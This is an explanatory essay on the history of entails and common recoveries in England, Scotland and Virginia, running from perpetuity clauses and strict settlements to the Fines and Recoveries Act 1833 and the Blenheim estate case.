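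According to the Ames Foundation's lecture outline *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, there are no examples of a third party's interest cutting another short in this way before the sixteenth century. Conveyancers began to create such interests using the statute.

The clause had to take effect before A finished his recovery, because a completed recovery barred everyone whose interest was to follow the entail, including D. Drafters therefore wrote that A would lose the land as soon as he attempted, agreed or "went about" to bar the entail. If the clause worked, A would lose the freehold before he could convey it to a tenant to the praecipe, and the recovery would fail.

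Lawyers called these provisions perpetuity clauses, and the judges struck them down in a series of cases that Coke reported. The clause in Corbet's Case, decided around 1600, treated a holder who tried to sell as if he had died, so that the land would pass to the next person in line. The judges held that a grantor could not end an entail for one living man and keep it going for others, because an entail ended when the family line died out.

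In Mildmay's Case (1605) they also objected that words such as "attempt" and "go about" were vague. A might have attempted to bar the entail when he asked a lawyer how to do it, or only when he signed a deed. If asking the lawyer was enough, a buyer could pay A for land that A had already lost, and D could claim it years later by producing a witness to what A had said.

A better drafter could have met this objection by naming a definite act, such as signing a deed to make a tenant to the praecipe. But by Mary Portington's Case (1613), the judges were relying on a reason that no rewording could overcome. Williams, citing that case, calls the right to suffer a recovery the "inseparable incident" of an entail. A grantor who gave an entail necessarily gave this right with it, and any clause meant to withhold it was void.

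### Was this reasoning circular?

The judges' argument resembles Littleton's point about the fee simple, that a grantor cannot give a thing and, in the same deed, take away part of what makes it that thing. The argument holds only if the power to suffer a recovery is part of an entail, and the main evidence for that was the courts' own practice since the 1440s. Holders had no such power under the entail of 1285. The judges had let them use recoveries to escape the grantor's terms, and later treated the power to do so as part of what he had granted.

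The statute De Donis makes the difficulty worse. It required the giver's wishes to be observed, and this applies especially to a deed that expressly forbids a recovery. A court following the statute would have enforced the clause unless it was too vague to apply.

Coke avoided the circular argument by relying on the rule on lineal warranties. Under that rule, De Donis had never protected an heir who received land of equal value, and a recovery gave him an equivalent through the judgment against the crier as common vouchee. On this view, the holder had been free to suffer a recovery ever since De Donis, and the courts of the 1440s only recognised that power. This also explains how a condition against selling by deed could be valid while a condition against a recovery was void. But it depends on treating the crier's promise of land as real compensation, which nobody believed it was.

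The rulings are easier to defend as a policy about what kinds of ownership a private person may create than as a deduction from the nature of an entail, which the word "inseparable" made them appear to be. If perpetuity clauses had worked, every careful conveyancer would have copied them into his next settlement, and recoveries would soon have been useless for newly settled land. Buyers would also have had to read every old deed to learn whether a particular tenant in tail could sell. The judges were entitled to worry about both results, but Parliament had chosen a different policy in 1285 and had not changed its mind.

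### Rights that survived a recovery

Judges did allow a few interests that a recovery could not destroy. In *Pells v Brown* (1620), a father left land by will to his younger son in fee simple, but the land was to pass to the elder brother if the younger died without issue in the elder's lifetime. The younger son suffered a recovery and died childless. The court held that the elder brother could still take the land. One judge, Doderidge, disagreed about the effect of the recovery because he feared that landowners would use such gifts to create perpetuities.

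The younger son had a fee simple that might be cut short, so the rule about the inseparable powers of a tenant in tail did not apply to him. His brother's right was also only a possibility, for which the brother would receive nothing under the theory of recompense.

Doderidge's fear came up again in the Duke of Norfolk's Case. Henry Howard's elder brother, Thomas, was not expected to have children, so Henry was likely to inherit the family's earldom. Their father put some land in trust for Henry in tail, but if Thomas died childless in Henry's lifetime, the land was to go to a younger brother, Charles. The trustees held the land for a term of 200 years. After their mother died, Henry suffered a common recovery and then persuaded the remaining trustee to convey the term to him. Thomas died childless in 1677, and Charles sued for the land in Chancery.

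The Lord Chancellor, Nottingham, decided for Charles in 1682. He condemned perpetuities, saying they "fight against God, for they pretend to such a Stability in human Affairs", but did not think this arrangement was one. He reasoned that a father should be able to provide for foreseeable events in his own family, and this event had to happen within a lifetime or not at all. Asked where he would draw the line, he said he would stop wherever a "visible Inconvenience" appeared. His successor reversed the decision, but the House of Lords restored it in 1685.

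The Ames Foundation outline points out that this decision favoured tying up land, despite Nottingham's language. Nineteenth-century judges turned his vague limit into a fixed one. A future interest was valid only if it was certain to begin, if it ever began, within the lifetime of someone already living plus twenty-one years. A landowner could therefore create a right that no recovery would break, provided that it depended on events within that period.

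### The strict settlement

Only a tenant in tail had the power to bar an entail by a recovery, which the judges called inseparable from the entail itself. If the grantor gave A the land only for life, A had no entail for a recovery to bar. Some drafters tried to repeat this for ever, with a life interest for A, then for his male heir, then for that man's male heir. The judges refused to allow such an endless chain in Perrot's Case (1580), so somebody eventually had to receive an entail.

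Conveyancers gave it to a person who could not yet use it. In the form that became standard during the seventeenth century, a father and his adult son settled the land in this order:

- The father held the land for his life, and his widow for hers.
- Trustees then held it for a fixed term, usually ten years, to pay the father's debts and raise portions, the lump sums due to his younger children.
- The son held it for his life.
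- Other trustees had an interest for as long as the father or son lived, to protect the rights of unborn children.
- The son's eldest son, not yet born, had the entail.
- Other relatives came next if that line failed.

The second set of trustees protected the unborn child's right. Until he was born, that right was a contingent remainder, which depended on an event that might not happen. If the son came to hold both his life interest and the reversion, the two could merge, and the child's remainder would disappear because nothing was left to support it. The trustees held an interest between the two, which prevented the merger. Conveyancers were using such trustees by 1600, but the courts did not firmly uphold the arrangement until 1732.

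The way a strict settlement divided ownership of the land is enough to explain why a living holder could not break the entail. The father had only a life interest. When his grandson was old enough to suffer a recovery, he would have an entail but no freehold in possession until the life tenants ahead of him died. The claimant in a recovery had to sue the freeholder, so the grandson needed the life tenant's help. Parliament kept this veto in 1833 by giving it to the protector of the settlement. Bogart and Richardson (2009), in *Making property productive*, instead say that the strict settlement blocked recoveries because it created interests that the Court of Chancery protected. Trusts were important for the portions and for the unborn child.

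### One generation, from birth to resettlement

Suppose A holds an estate for life, and his son B, born after the last settlement, has the entail. The estate yields £1,000 a year and would sell for £25,000 in fee simple. While B is a child, he cannot make a binding conveyance, so nobody can change the settlement.

At twenty-one, B has good prospects but no income. In the Ames Foundation outline's hypothetical example, he asks his father, A, for money to spend the season in London, and A agrees on condition that they visit the family solicitor first. If B joins him in a recovery and a new settlement, A will give him £200 a year from the rents for as long as A lives.

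The two then resettle the estate, as the Barkers did in Blackstone's example. The recovery destroys the old entail, and the deed they have already signed gives A the estate for life, B a life interest after A's death, and B's unborn eldest son the new entail. The deed also lets A provide for his daughters and younger sons on terms that suit the family now.

Suppose A lives another twenty years and B dies twenty years after him. If B refuses, he gets nothing from the estate until he is forty-one, when he can suffer a recovery alone and sell it. By agreeing, he gets £200 a year until A dies and the full rents afterwards, but he can never sell the estate or leave it by will. At 4 per cent interest, the allowance is worth about £2,700 to B at twenty-one. The power to dispose of a £25,000 estate at his death, forty years later, is worth about £5,200, so he gives up roughly £2,500 by signing.

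Many sons would still have accepted. If B expects to leave the estate to his eldest son anyway, he gives up a power he did not plan to use. He gets the £200 when he has no other income and may want to marry. His alternative is to levy a fine without his father and borrow against the resulting base fee on poor terms. A has the present income, so he can wait.

So the entail that mattered to the family lasted only about a generation at a time. When B's son came of age, B would make him a similar offer.

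According to *Appendix F Of A Contingent Remainder*, no draftsman had produced a settlement that tied up land as far as the great-grandchildren, even though clients often asked conveyancers for "as strict an entail as possible" and the Court of Chancery sometimes had to draw up strict settlements itself. The appendix infers that the law did not permit such a settlement, which is reasonable, since so many lawyers had been paid to tie up land for as long as the law allowed.

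### When the father died too soon

The plan depended on A living until B was twenty-one. If A died when B was ten, B came of age as tenant in tail in possession and could suffer a recovery without anyone's permission. Nobody could bargain with him over an allowance, because he already had the rents.

Some of these young men may have resettled the land anyway, under pressure from their mothers or from what other families expected of an heir. The Ames Foundation outline suggests this but says the research has yet to be done.

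Chance could also make a settlement last longer than usual. Bogart and Richardson explain that if the life tenant died without a surviving son, the land could pass to a relative who was already alive when the settlement was made. That relative could not free the land until he had a son who reached twenty-one, so the old terms might bind the family for several more decades.

### How much land, and how well did it hold together?

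Bogart and Richardson report that estimates of the share of English land under strict settlement at its peak run from a quarter to three-quarters. The estimates vary so widely partly because settlements were private documents. Life tenants, trustees and lawyers kept the copies, and no public office recorded them all. The University of Nottingham states that most big landed estates were settled. This is compatible with even the lowest estimate, because smaller owners held a great deal of land and settled it less consistently.

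Historians have long argued about what strict settlements achieved. *Family matters* (Beckett, 1996), a review of books by John Habakkuk and Eileen Spring, lists contributions to the debate going back to a 1940 article by Habakkuk. Habakkuk connected the strict settlement with the growth of great estates between 1680 and 1740. An owner who held only for life could not sell the land to pay his debts, and trustees could mortgage the estate to raise his daughters' portions without breaking it up. Large estates therefore gained land by marriage and purchase and seldom lost it.

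Lloyd Bonfield objected in 1979 that this required fathers to live long enough, since families often resettled their land when the eldest son married, and many fathers were dead by then. Barbara English and John Saville replied that a family could resettle when the son came of age at twenty-one, usually years before he married, and that landowners also made settlements by will. Their reply weakens Bonfield's objection but does not fully answer it. Even if two fathers in three lived to see the heir turn twenty-one, only about three families in ten would have had a father alive at the right time in three successive generations. In the rest, at least one heir would have been free to sell the estate.

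Spring and Bonfield also disagreed about whom the settlement served. Bonfield emphasised that it guaranteed portions to younger children before they were born, so their father could not later leave them with nothing. Spring compared daughters' portions with what they would have received under the ordinary rules of inheritance, which gave daughters the land if there were no sons. By that measure, the settlement often gave a daughter money while the estate she would have inherited went to an uncle or male cousin. Both descriptions can be true of the same deed, since it secured a portion for a girl who had brothers but might deprive her of the land if she had none.

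The number of private Acts of Parliament is some evidence that settlements were hard to break. A life tenant could not sell, mortgage or grant long leases unless the settlement allowed it, and he might have to pay damages if he felled timber or opened a mine. If he could not wait for a son to grow up, he could petition Parliament for an estate Act to change the terms for his family's land. Bogart and Richardson count about 3,500 Acts altering rights of this kind between 1660 and 1830, roughly twenty a year. Landowners would not have petitioned so often if there had been an easier way to change a settlement. Unlike the judges in a recovery, Parliament examined each request openly and checked that it protected others with rights in the land.

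## What happened where statute blocked the recovery?

English judges would not let a private deed take away a tenant in tail's power to suffer a recovery, but they had to obey an Act of Parliament that did. Parliament passed a few such Acts to protect particular people, and a few English estates, including Blenheim, were entailed by their own Acts. Scotland never had the common recovery, and Virginia banned it from 1705. Most of these restrictions lasted a long time, although some landowners found other ways around them.

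### Widows, the Crown and life tenants

The Parliament that strengthened the fine in 1489–90 also passed an Act against "collusions and feigned actions", now called the Collusive Actions Act 1488. It concerned statutes that let any member of the public sue an offender and keep part of the penalty. An offender could get a friend to sue him first, lose on easy terms, and use that judgment to block an honest claimant. The Act allowed the honest claimant to reply that the earlier suit was a sham. Despite its name, it did not affect recoveries, which were a much more common kind of collusive lawsuit. The Irish Parliament later expressly approved recoveries. A clause in the Irish Statute Book's *Conveyancing Act, 1634* states that they would bind people with remainders and reversions just as before.

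In 1495 the English Parliament banned some recoveries by widows. The Act covered land that a woman held in dower, for life or in tail, if it had come from her husband or his ancestors. If she suffered a recovery of it "by Covin" (a secret agreement to harm someone else), the recovery was void, and the person entitled to the land after her death could enter and take it.

Suppose A settles a manor on himself and his wife in tail, then dies and leaves a son, B. The widow remarries, and her new husband wants to sell. Before 1495 the couple could suffer a recovery, and B would lose the manor. A widow who held only for life could do similar harm by selling with a warranty. *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912) explains that such a warranty was collateral and so normally barred the heir. The 1495 Act made both the recovery and the sale void.

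The only reason stated in the Act is "certain reasonable Considerations", but it clearly favoured the husband's heirs. The landowners in Parliament could expect to leave widows, and the Act protected their land after their deaths without limiting what they could do with it while they lived. To protect B against his father in the same way, they would have had to give up the father's power over their own land.

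The judges enforced this Act more vigorously than they had enforced De Donis. In *Wimbishe v Tailbois*, a widow who had suffered a recovery on a false title argued that the Act's wording did not cover the way she held the land. The judges thought it did, and that the Act's purpose would have covered her even if its words had not. They also said the heir could enter at once, while the widow was alive, though a mistake in the pleadings prevented them from giving judgment. Later courts applied the Act to trusts. In one case that Alexander describes, a childless widow suffered a recovery and left the land by will to pay her debts. The court gave the land to her husband's heir instead of her creditors.

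The judges also used the Act's purpose to limit it. In *Eyston v Studd*, a couple had resettled land that the wife inherited from her family, and after her husband's death she wanted to sell it. The wording of the Act covered her, but the judges let her sell because it would be "contrary to all reason" to stop her from disposing of her own inheritance. They reached a similar result where a wife's father had provided the land, even though the husband's father had paid £400 as part of the bargain.

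A widow could still suffer a recovery if the heir agreed. The Act gave the heir a veto but still allowed the land to be sold, and mother and son could resettle it together. When Parliament abolished recoveries in 1833, it kept the consent requirement for widows under existing settlements (Irish Statute Book, *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833*, section 16).

The Act of 1542 protected entails that the king had granted and in which the Crown kept the reversion, such as a manor given to a loyal servant and his descendants. According to Blackstone, a recovery of such land barred neither the entail nor the reversion. The king's interest in the land therefore gave the servant's heirs a protection that heirs in an ordinary family lacked.

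The Crown was well placed to get its Act because no bill could become law without the king's assent. Most landowners had nothing to lose from the Act, since it affected only those who held such grants. The best evidence that it worked is that Parliament preserved it in 1833 and repealed it only with effect from 1970, long after the last common recovery. Buyers could find out whether it applied because royal grants were on record.

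In 1572 Parliament dealt with recoveries by people who held land only for life. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the common law already protected the next owner. One argument appears in Leonard's law reports, which Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English texts, reproduces. In that case, a life tenant had sold his interest, and the parties had arranged a recovery for the buyer's benefit in which the life tenant appeared as a warrantor. The speaker called this "manifest covin" and argued that the holder of the reversion could enter the land immediately. He added that "these common Recoveries are used to dock a Remainder in tail", where "dock" means to cut off.

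Every recovery by a tenant in tail also involved the collusion that he condemned. But the person who lost land to a life tenant was often the landowner who had granted the life interest, or his heir. Such an owner expected the land back within one lifetime and might need its rents to support his family. Many landowners in Parliament had let farms for life or were waiting for a widowed mother's share of the family land, so they had more to fear than to gain from recoveries by life tenants.

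Blackstone reports that after the Act no life tenant could suffer a recovery that bound the people entitled after him. But if the next person in line had an entail, the parties could obtain his consent by vouching him, as Abraham and Cecilia Barker did with John. The Act also mattered to the strict settlement, because it stopped a father who held the land only for life from destroying his son's entail by a recovery of his own.

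### Scotland's registered entails

The Scottish word for an entail was *tailzie*. The Scottish Parliament's Entail Act of 1685 allowed a landowner to name a line of heirs and forbid each of them to sell. As the University of Virginia School of Law's *Legal Subject* page on entail explains, an effective deed needed three kinds of clause:

- Prohibitory clauses forbade the holder to sell the land, borrow against it or change the line of heirs.
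- Irritant clauses made any such transaction void.
- Resolutive clauses took the estate away from a holder who attempted one.

English landowners had tried similar wording in the perpetuity clauses that judges struck down. In Scotland a statute authorised such wording, and the holder of an entailed estate had no common recovery to break the entail, so he could in effect sell only the income for his own lifetime.

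The deed also had to be on a public register. John Hamilton Dempster, for example, signed an entail of land in Sutherland in October 1799, and it went on the Register of Tailzies in November 1802. A buyer could search the register before paying, whereas under English perpetuity clauses he would have had to study every old family deed.

*The End of Entail* (Priest 2015) quotes Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that more than a fifth of Scotland, and perhaps more than a third, was supposed to be under strict entail. Smith was repeating a common belief, which explains the wide range, and he strongly disliked entails. Even his higher figure is near the low end of the estimates for English land under strict settlement. The main difference between the two countries was how long the restraint lasted. An English father and son could free their estate when the son came of age, whereas a sound Scottish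 entail bound the son, the grandson and every later heir.

Scottish judges looked for mistakes in the deeds. According to an 1875 article in The Spectator, the courts treated the slightest error as fatal, even an unimportant word written over an erasure, and a considerable proportion of entails contained an error. The writer thought this had saved much of the country from remaining entailed. But it helped only families whose lawyers had been careless, whereas nearly any English tenant in tail in possession could suffer a recovery if he could pay for it.

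Critics said that entailed land was badly farmed. In 1846 The Spectator reported that a Mr Oswald of Auchincruive had told a Commons committee that entailed land could often be recognised by its poor cultivation. This is one man's impression, in an article hostile to entails, but it has a plausible explanation. A holder who wanted to spend £500 on drains could not mortgage the land to raise the money. If he used his own money and died soon afterwards, his heir got the benefit, and his younger children got nothing from the £500 they might have needed.

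Parliament first allowed exceptions. A treatise on Scottish entails in the Distant Reader collection lists a 1770 Act to encourage improvements on entailed land and an 1824 Act that let holders provide for a surviving wife or husband. Some families obtained private Acts. In 1836, for example, *An Act to vest Part of the Entailed Estate of Skibo* released some of Dempster's land to trustees, who could sell it.

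The *Entail Amendment Act 1848* brought general release in Scotland. In its preamble, Parliament blamed the law of entail for "serious evils, both to heirs of entail and to the community at large". For entails made from August 1848, an heir born after the date of the deed could end the entail by himself once he was an adult and in possession. Suppose a landowner made an entail in 1850 and his grandson was born in 1860. If the grandson had inherited by 1881, he could free the land when he turned twenty-one that year. A new Scottish entail could therefore last little longer than an English strict settlement.

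For older entails, an heir born before the Act needed the consent of one or more of those next in line, while an heir born after it needed no consent. This partly protected people who already expected to inherit, but not descendants who were not yet born. In 1882 Parliament extended this system of consents to heirs under newer entails who were born too early to act alone. Under the *Entail (Scotland) Act, 1882*, the only remaining heir needed no consent but still had to apply to the court.

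Scottish heirs waited until 1848 for a general power that English holders had used since the 1440s. But the heirs next in line could bargain over their consent, and the process required no fictitious trespasser or warranty. The 1685 Act stopped applying to new entails in 1914 and was repealed in November 2004.

### Virginia's private Acts

Virginia's colonists brought entails from England and could have brought the recovery too. But in 1705 their assembly made it unlawful to "suffer any recovery", or use any other means, to bar an entail without an Act of the assembly. It declared anything done in breach "null and void", and repeated the ban in 1710.

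It is uncertain why Virginia's legislators banned recoveries. Some other colonies lacked lawyers who could manage a recovery, but Priest points out that Virginia had enough of them. The historian Holly Brewer, whose 1997 article Priest cites, infers that the legislators wanted to introduce a type of feudalism. Brewer estimates that 50 to 75 per cent of Virginia's privately owned land was entailed. If so, the ban was far more than a concession to a few great families.

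A holder who wanted to sell had to ask the assembly for a private Act, as George Brooke did in 1769. Churches in the parish announced his plan on three successive Sundays, which gave notice to the people affected. The Act in USGenWeb's *Laws of Virginia, November 1769* gave him a tract in King William County in fee simple. In exchange, it placed a more valuable tract in King and Queen County under the old entail.

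Brooke's heir therefore received other land in place of what he lost. *Orndoff v. Turman*, a later Virginia case, describes such Acts as giving "a real recompense, instead of the fictitious one".

Priest counts 136 Acts that removed entails, eleven more than the historian C. Ray Keim found. That is about two a year over the seventy-one years of the ban, whereas English landowners suffered 240 recoveries in 1502 alone. England had several times as many people, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Several petitioners said that they had too few slaves to work their entailed land and wanted to sell some of the land to buy more slaves. Others had debts to pay.

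The count leaves out small estates, whose holders could use a cheaper procedure under a later Act. They obtained a writ called *ad quod damnum* ("to what damage"), which ordered an official inquiry, and could then bar the entail by deed. According to Hall Approved's text of *Carter v. Tyler*, Bushrod Washington, arguing for a client in 1797, said that this procedure required notice as well.

Larger owners learned to combine the two methods. Suppose A persuades the assembly to free a large plantation, on condition that he entails other land of equal value. He buys and entails ten small tracts. Later he frees each tract with its own writ and sells it. Every step is lawful, but B has lost both the plantation and its replacement. Priest cites evidence that holders did this. Landon Carter, a Virginia planter, tried to add a clause against it to every private Act, but the assembly refused.

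Virginians could also use a collusive lawsuit to break an entail of slaves. The colony's law classed enslaved people as real estate and allowed an owner to entail them with his land, but creditors could seize them for the current holder's debts. In 1748 a committee of the legislature warned that an "unthrifty or designing tenant" could borrow money, admit the debt in court, and have his creditors take the entailed slaves. The holder would keep the loan, and his heir would lose the inheritance. The committee did not say how many holders had done this, but its warning shows that a lawsuit other than the common recovery could defeat an entail.

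In 1776 Thomas Jefferson introduced a bill that turned every entail in Virginia into a fee simple. In his autobiography, he complains that entails had created "a distinct set of families", privileged by law in keeping their wealth. The preamble of the Act, which Encyclopedia Virginia reproduces, gives more practical reasons: entails misled traders who gave credit to a man because he appeared to own an estate, they made young people disobedient to their parents, and the private Acts took up much of the legislature's time. Carter was the bill's main opponent and complained to George Washington that it robbed future generations of their estates.

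Priest thinks that slavery, as well as republican ideas, was part of the explanation, since planters had an interest in land that they could easily buy and sell. The petitions for private Acts partly support this, but they show only what individual holders wanted, and legislators might have voted for the bill for different reasons.

The Act of 1776 had a loophole. It expressly covered remainders that followed a life interest "or any lesser estate", but an entail ranked above a life interest. Lawyers noticed that a grantor might therefore avoid the Act by placing one entail after another. In 1785 the assembly closed the loophole by declaring every entail that existed in October 1776 a fee simple.

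### The entail of Blenheim

Queen Anne gave the manor of Woodstock to the first Duke of Marlborough in 1705 as a reward for his victory at Blenheim. Cambrian Chambers' *Dukes of Marlborough* (2015) notes that she granted it in fee simple, so at first he could have sold it. A 1706 Act of Parliament then settled the estate on his successors and prohibited any duke from hindering the next one's enjoyment of it, so no duke could suffer an effective recovery. The estate stayed entailed even after Parliament replaced recoveries with a simple deed in 1833, because section 18 of the 1833 Act withheld the new power from anyone whom the Act of 1542 "or any other Act" prevented from barring his entail, as the Irish Statute Book shows.

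Parliament later gave the dukes other powers. The Settled Land Act 1882 let people who held settled land for life sell it, and did not exclude estates such as Blenheim. The proceeds remained subject to the settlement, so the next duke had an interest in the money instead of the land. Section 64 of the Settled Land Act 1925 went further, allowing a court to authorise almost any transaction that an absolute owner could carry out, if it benefited the land or the beneficiaries of the settlement.

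In the 1990s the eleventh duke and his trustees decided that his eldest son, the Marquess of Blandford, could not manage the estate. According to Cambrian Chambers, the duke went to court in 1993 so that his younger son could inherit. Under the more modest scheme that reached judgment, the duke would convey the estate to new trustees, and after his death the marquess would have a protected life interest, which he could lose if he tried to sell it or went bankrupt. The marquess did not consent to this scheme.

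In *Hambro v Duke of Marlborough*, summarised by Tan (1994) in *Law Report*, the marquess argued that section 64 did not let a court change the rights of a capable adult against his will. Earlier cases had approved changes on behalf of children, unborn descendants and others who could not consent for themselves. Mr Justice Morritt replied that nothing in the section limited it to such people. The section instead protected the marquess by requiring a benefit to the land or to all the beneficiaries.

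The marquess also relied on the Act of 1706. The judge agreed that the scheme would hinder him, because it restricted his life interest and reduced his right to money from timber sales. But he held that the old prohibition did not stop a duke from using powers Parliament had granted later, even if doing so would "hinder, bar or disinherit" his successor.

The first part of this reasoning is strong, because the power of sale would have meant little at Blenheim if any hindrance to the next duke had made a sale unlawful. The argument extends less easily from a sale to a change in the heir's own rights. After a sale, the next duke has an interest in the money, but under this scheme the marquess lost control of the estate and got no equivalent power. Parliament had not said in 1925 that it meant to allow this. The judge's main answer was that a court had to find some benefit before approving the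 change.

Unlike the heirs in a common recovery, the marquess knew about the case, and his barristers argued against the scheme before the judge decided. Under the new arrangement, he would have the right to live in the palace's private apartments after his father's death, while the trustees would manage the estate, according to The Independent's *Duke wins right to stop Blenheim passing to errant heir*.

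## What did the Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 change?

Most English landowners could end an entail by a recovery, and only a few were prevented by a special Act. By the 1820s their usual complaint was that the lawsuit was slow and expensive and sometimes failed. In 1833 Parliament abolished recoveries and fines and let a tenant in tail end the entail with a deed instead.

### What was wrong with the old suits

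A royal commission on the law of land criticised fines and recoveries in its first report, in May 1829. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Lansdowne drew on the commissioners' work in April 1830 when he told the House of Lords that these suits involved "great delay and expense, and hazard".

John Campbell, one of the commissioners, later told the Commons that the proceedings had to pass through nearly twenty offices, with danger, delay and cost in each (Hansard, *law or real property*). He was promoting his own bill and gave no figure in pounds, but Williams made the same complaint. Waiting for the next law term could add months.

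A buyer could lose his land long after the sale because of an error of form. Hansard reports that in December 1831 a member named Spence told the Commons about a Chancery suit that had come up two days earlier. The claimant wanted to undo all dealings with a property since 1723 because of a flaw in a fine made that year. According to Spence, the court had sided with the claimant.

Parliament used several sections of the 1833 Act to repair old suits, so the Act, which the Irish Statute Book prints as passed, is good evidence of what had gone wrong. Sections 7 and 8 deal with records in which a clerk had got a party's name wrong or left out some of the land. If a farm had five fields and the record of the recovery listed four, the buyer could now keep the fifth, provided the accompanying deed showed that the parties had meant to include it. Section 10 validated recoveries in which someone had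 failed to enrol the first deed in time.

Section 11 dealt with recoveries in which the defendant did not hold the freehold. Suppose trustees held the legal title to A's farm while A took all the rents. If A conveyed the farm to a friend so that the buyer could sue the friend, the friend did not get the legal title, and the recovery was void. Section 11 made such a recovery valid if the person entitled to the rents had conveyed his interest in time.

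Section 12 limited these repairs. It left a faulty recovery void if a court had already reversed it, if someone had since dealt with the land in the belief that the recovery was void, or if the person it should have barred was in possession. An heir who had already taken advantage of a mistake could therefore keep his gain, but one who had not yet acted usually lost his chance.

### Why reform took so long

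In the 1760s, Blackstone proposed letting a tenant in tail bar his entail by a deed enrolled in court, but Parliament did not take up this simple remedy for more than sixty years. The Real Property Commission was appointed in February 1828 and produced the last of its four reports in April 1833 (Sokol 1992, *Jeremy Bentham and the Real Property Commission of 1828*).

The commission's membership caused an argument at once because it left out James Humphreys, a conveyancer who had published a book calling for reform. Robert Peel, the minister who chose the members, explained in the June 1828 debate recorded in Hansard that Humphreys's book had started a controversy, so appointing him would have meant appointing his opponents too. Henry Brougham thought this absurd. He told the House of a learned opponent who would reportedly "rather have his bowels torn out" than see fines and recoveries abolished,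 and asked what use such a man would be on a commission with Humphreys. Brougham was telling the story for effect and did not name the lawyer.

The commissioners recommended abolishing fines and recoveries in their first report, even though Humphreys had been left off the commission. Peter Bellinger Brodie, a conveyancer on the commission, wrote that part of the report and then drafted the bill.

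When Lansdowne asked for a government bill in April 1830, the Lord Chancellor refused to legislate on one point before he had a view of the whole. The commissioners had advised this because their proposals depended on one another. Campbell introduced Brodie's bill anyway and reintroduced it in the next session.

The few opponents in these debates were mild. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Wetherell denied in October 1831 that fines and recoveries were a relic of barbarous times but accepted that some improvement was needed. Daniel O'Connell, the Irish leader and a barrister, had doubts about Campbell's proposed replacement, but Hansard records him supporting the bill by June 1832, arguing that useless forms cost landowners money and endangered their titles. Others in that debate asked only for a delay, because the members who understood the details were absent.

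Campbell blamed the indifference of members. On some days when he meant to bring on his bills, too few came for the House to sit, and on others they left when the business was announced. These were also the years of the struggle over the Reform Bill, which would have crowded out a measure on conveyancing even if members had been interested. Campbell exaggerated the earlier neglect, though, when he said that nobody had altered the law of land since Charles II, because Parliament had amended the law on recoveries under Anne and again under George II.

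By early 1833 Campbell was Solicitor General and could bring in the bill as a member of the government. Hansard for 13 March lists its second reading in the Commons alongside those of related bills, and the bill became law on 28 August.

### A deed in place of a lawsuit

Section 2 of the Act abolished fines and recoveries after 31 December 1833, except in suits where the parties had already obtained a writ. Under section 3, people who had earlier contracted to suffer a recovery had to make a deed under the Act instead. If no such deed could achieve everything they had promised, they had to sign one declaring that they wanted it to have the same effect as a recovery, and the Act gave it that effect.

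Section 15 gave a tenant in tail "full Power to dispose of" the land in fee simple. Without it, section 2 would have gone a long way towards restoring the law of 1285, because De Donis was still in force and a tenant in tail who could no longer use a recovery or a fine would have had no reliable way round it. Campbell had told the Commons that the bill would let landowners do by a simple deed what they already did "circuitously, and at great expense". The Act left B and C as exposed as they had been before.

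Section 15 closely follows the effect of the double voucher. A deed under the section bars everyone who claims under any entail that the person making it holds or could claim, so an heir cannot later claim under a great-grandfather's deed. It also bars those whose rights begin when the entail ends, such as C. Like a recovery, it does not bar a cousin whose claim comes through an older branch of the family.

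Parliament also abolished the older method of breaking an entail by warranty. Section 14 made any warranty that a tenant in tail gave after 1833 void against his heirs and anyone who was to take the land after them. Without this section, a seller could still have tried to avoid the new procedure by binding his son with a warranty and leaving him other land of equal value.

To bar the entail, the tenant in tail had to make a deed and have it enrolled in the Court of Chancery within six months. Ordinary leases of up to twenty-one years at close to the full rent did not need enrolment. He could not bar the entail by will or by a contract to sell. If he agreed to sell his farm but died before making the deed, the next person entitled under the entail took the farm free of the contract. Once he had made the deed, he no longer had to live until the next law term. Under section 74, an enrolled deed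 operated as though the law had never required enrolment, so it should have been effective even if he died before it was enrolled.

Enrolment made the deed public, but nobody had to tell B or C about it. Chancery could set a fee for enrolment, as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had suggested. The government did not back Campbell's separate plan for a general register of deeds. A buyer could therefore search Chancery's records for a deed that had ended an entail, but still had no general register in which to look for the deed that had created the entail.

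### The protector of the settlement

The father's veto in a strict settlement had depended on the rule that a claimant must sue the freeholder. Parliament abolished the lawsuit but kept the veto by creating a new office, the protector of the settlement.

The protector was normally the person with the first life interest under the settlement, ahead of the entail. With his consent, the tenant in tail could convey the fee simple. Without that consent, section 34 let the tenant bar only those who claimed under the entail, so the buyer received a base fee, as he would have from a fine.

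The rules improved on the old veto by no longer letting it pass to whoever bought the life interest. Suppose A held for life, fell into debt and sold his interest to a moneylender. Before 1834 the moneylender then had the freehold, so B needed his co-operation and might have had to pay for it. Under section 22, A remained the protector even after selling his interest or going bankrupt. For sales already made, Parliament left the veto with whoever had it.

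A landowner making a settlement could appoint up to three living people as protector in place of the life tenant, so a grandfather who thought his son weak could keep the decision from him. The appointed protectors could serve only as long as the life tenant might have done, so they could not guard an entail for ever. A tenant in tail in possession had no protector and could sell alone.

Despite the name, the protector owed the family no duty. Section 36 declared that he was not a trustee of his power to consent and forbade the courts of equity to restrain him. It also made void any "Device, Shift, or Contrivance" for controlling his decision, including his own promise to refuse. A settlement could not, for example, make A pay C £1,000 for consenting. Seventeenth-century judges had struck down private clauses against recoveries, and Parliament gave the new procedure similar protection.

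Section 37 let the father bargain over his consent. Courts of equity normally stopped a person who held a power for someone else's benefit from using it to get something for himself, but Parliament exempted dealings between the protector and the tenant in tail from this rule. A could therefore ask for money or new terms in return for his consent, and B could offer them. Fathers and sons could carry on resettling their estates each generation without going to court.

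### The £100 farm under the new Act

Suppose a settlement gives a farm to A for life, then to his adult son B in tail, with a remainder to C. The farm yields £100 a year, and a buyer offers £2,500.

B signs a deed conveying the fee simple to the buyer. A signs it too, both to consent as protector and to convey his own life interest. He conveys the life interest because section 15 left untouched any right that came before the entail. If he only consented, the buyer would have to wait for him to die. After both have signed, the buyer has the deed enrolled.

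The Act did not specify how A and B should share the price. If everyone expects A to live another fifteen years, his interest is worth about £1,110 at 4 per cent, which leaves about £1,390 for B. C and any children B may have get nothing.

| Stage of a recovery with double voucher | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| The life tenant joins in the deed that makes the tenant to the praecipe | The life tenant's consent as protector |
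| The demandant sues, alleging Hugh Hunt's trespass | Nothing |
| The tenant in tail is vouched and answers for every entail he could claim under | The wording of section 15, which covers all of those entails |
| The crier accepts the warranty, leaves court and defaults | Nothing |
| The court orders the crier to provide land of equal value | Nothing |
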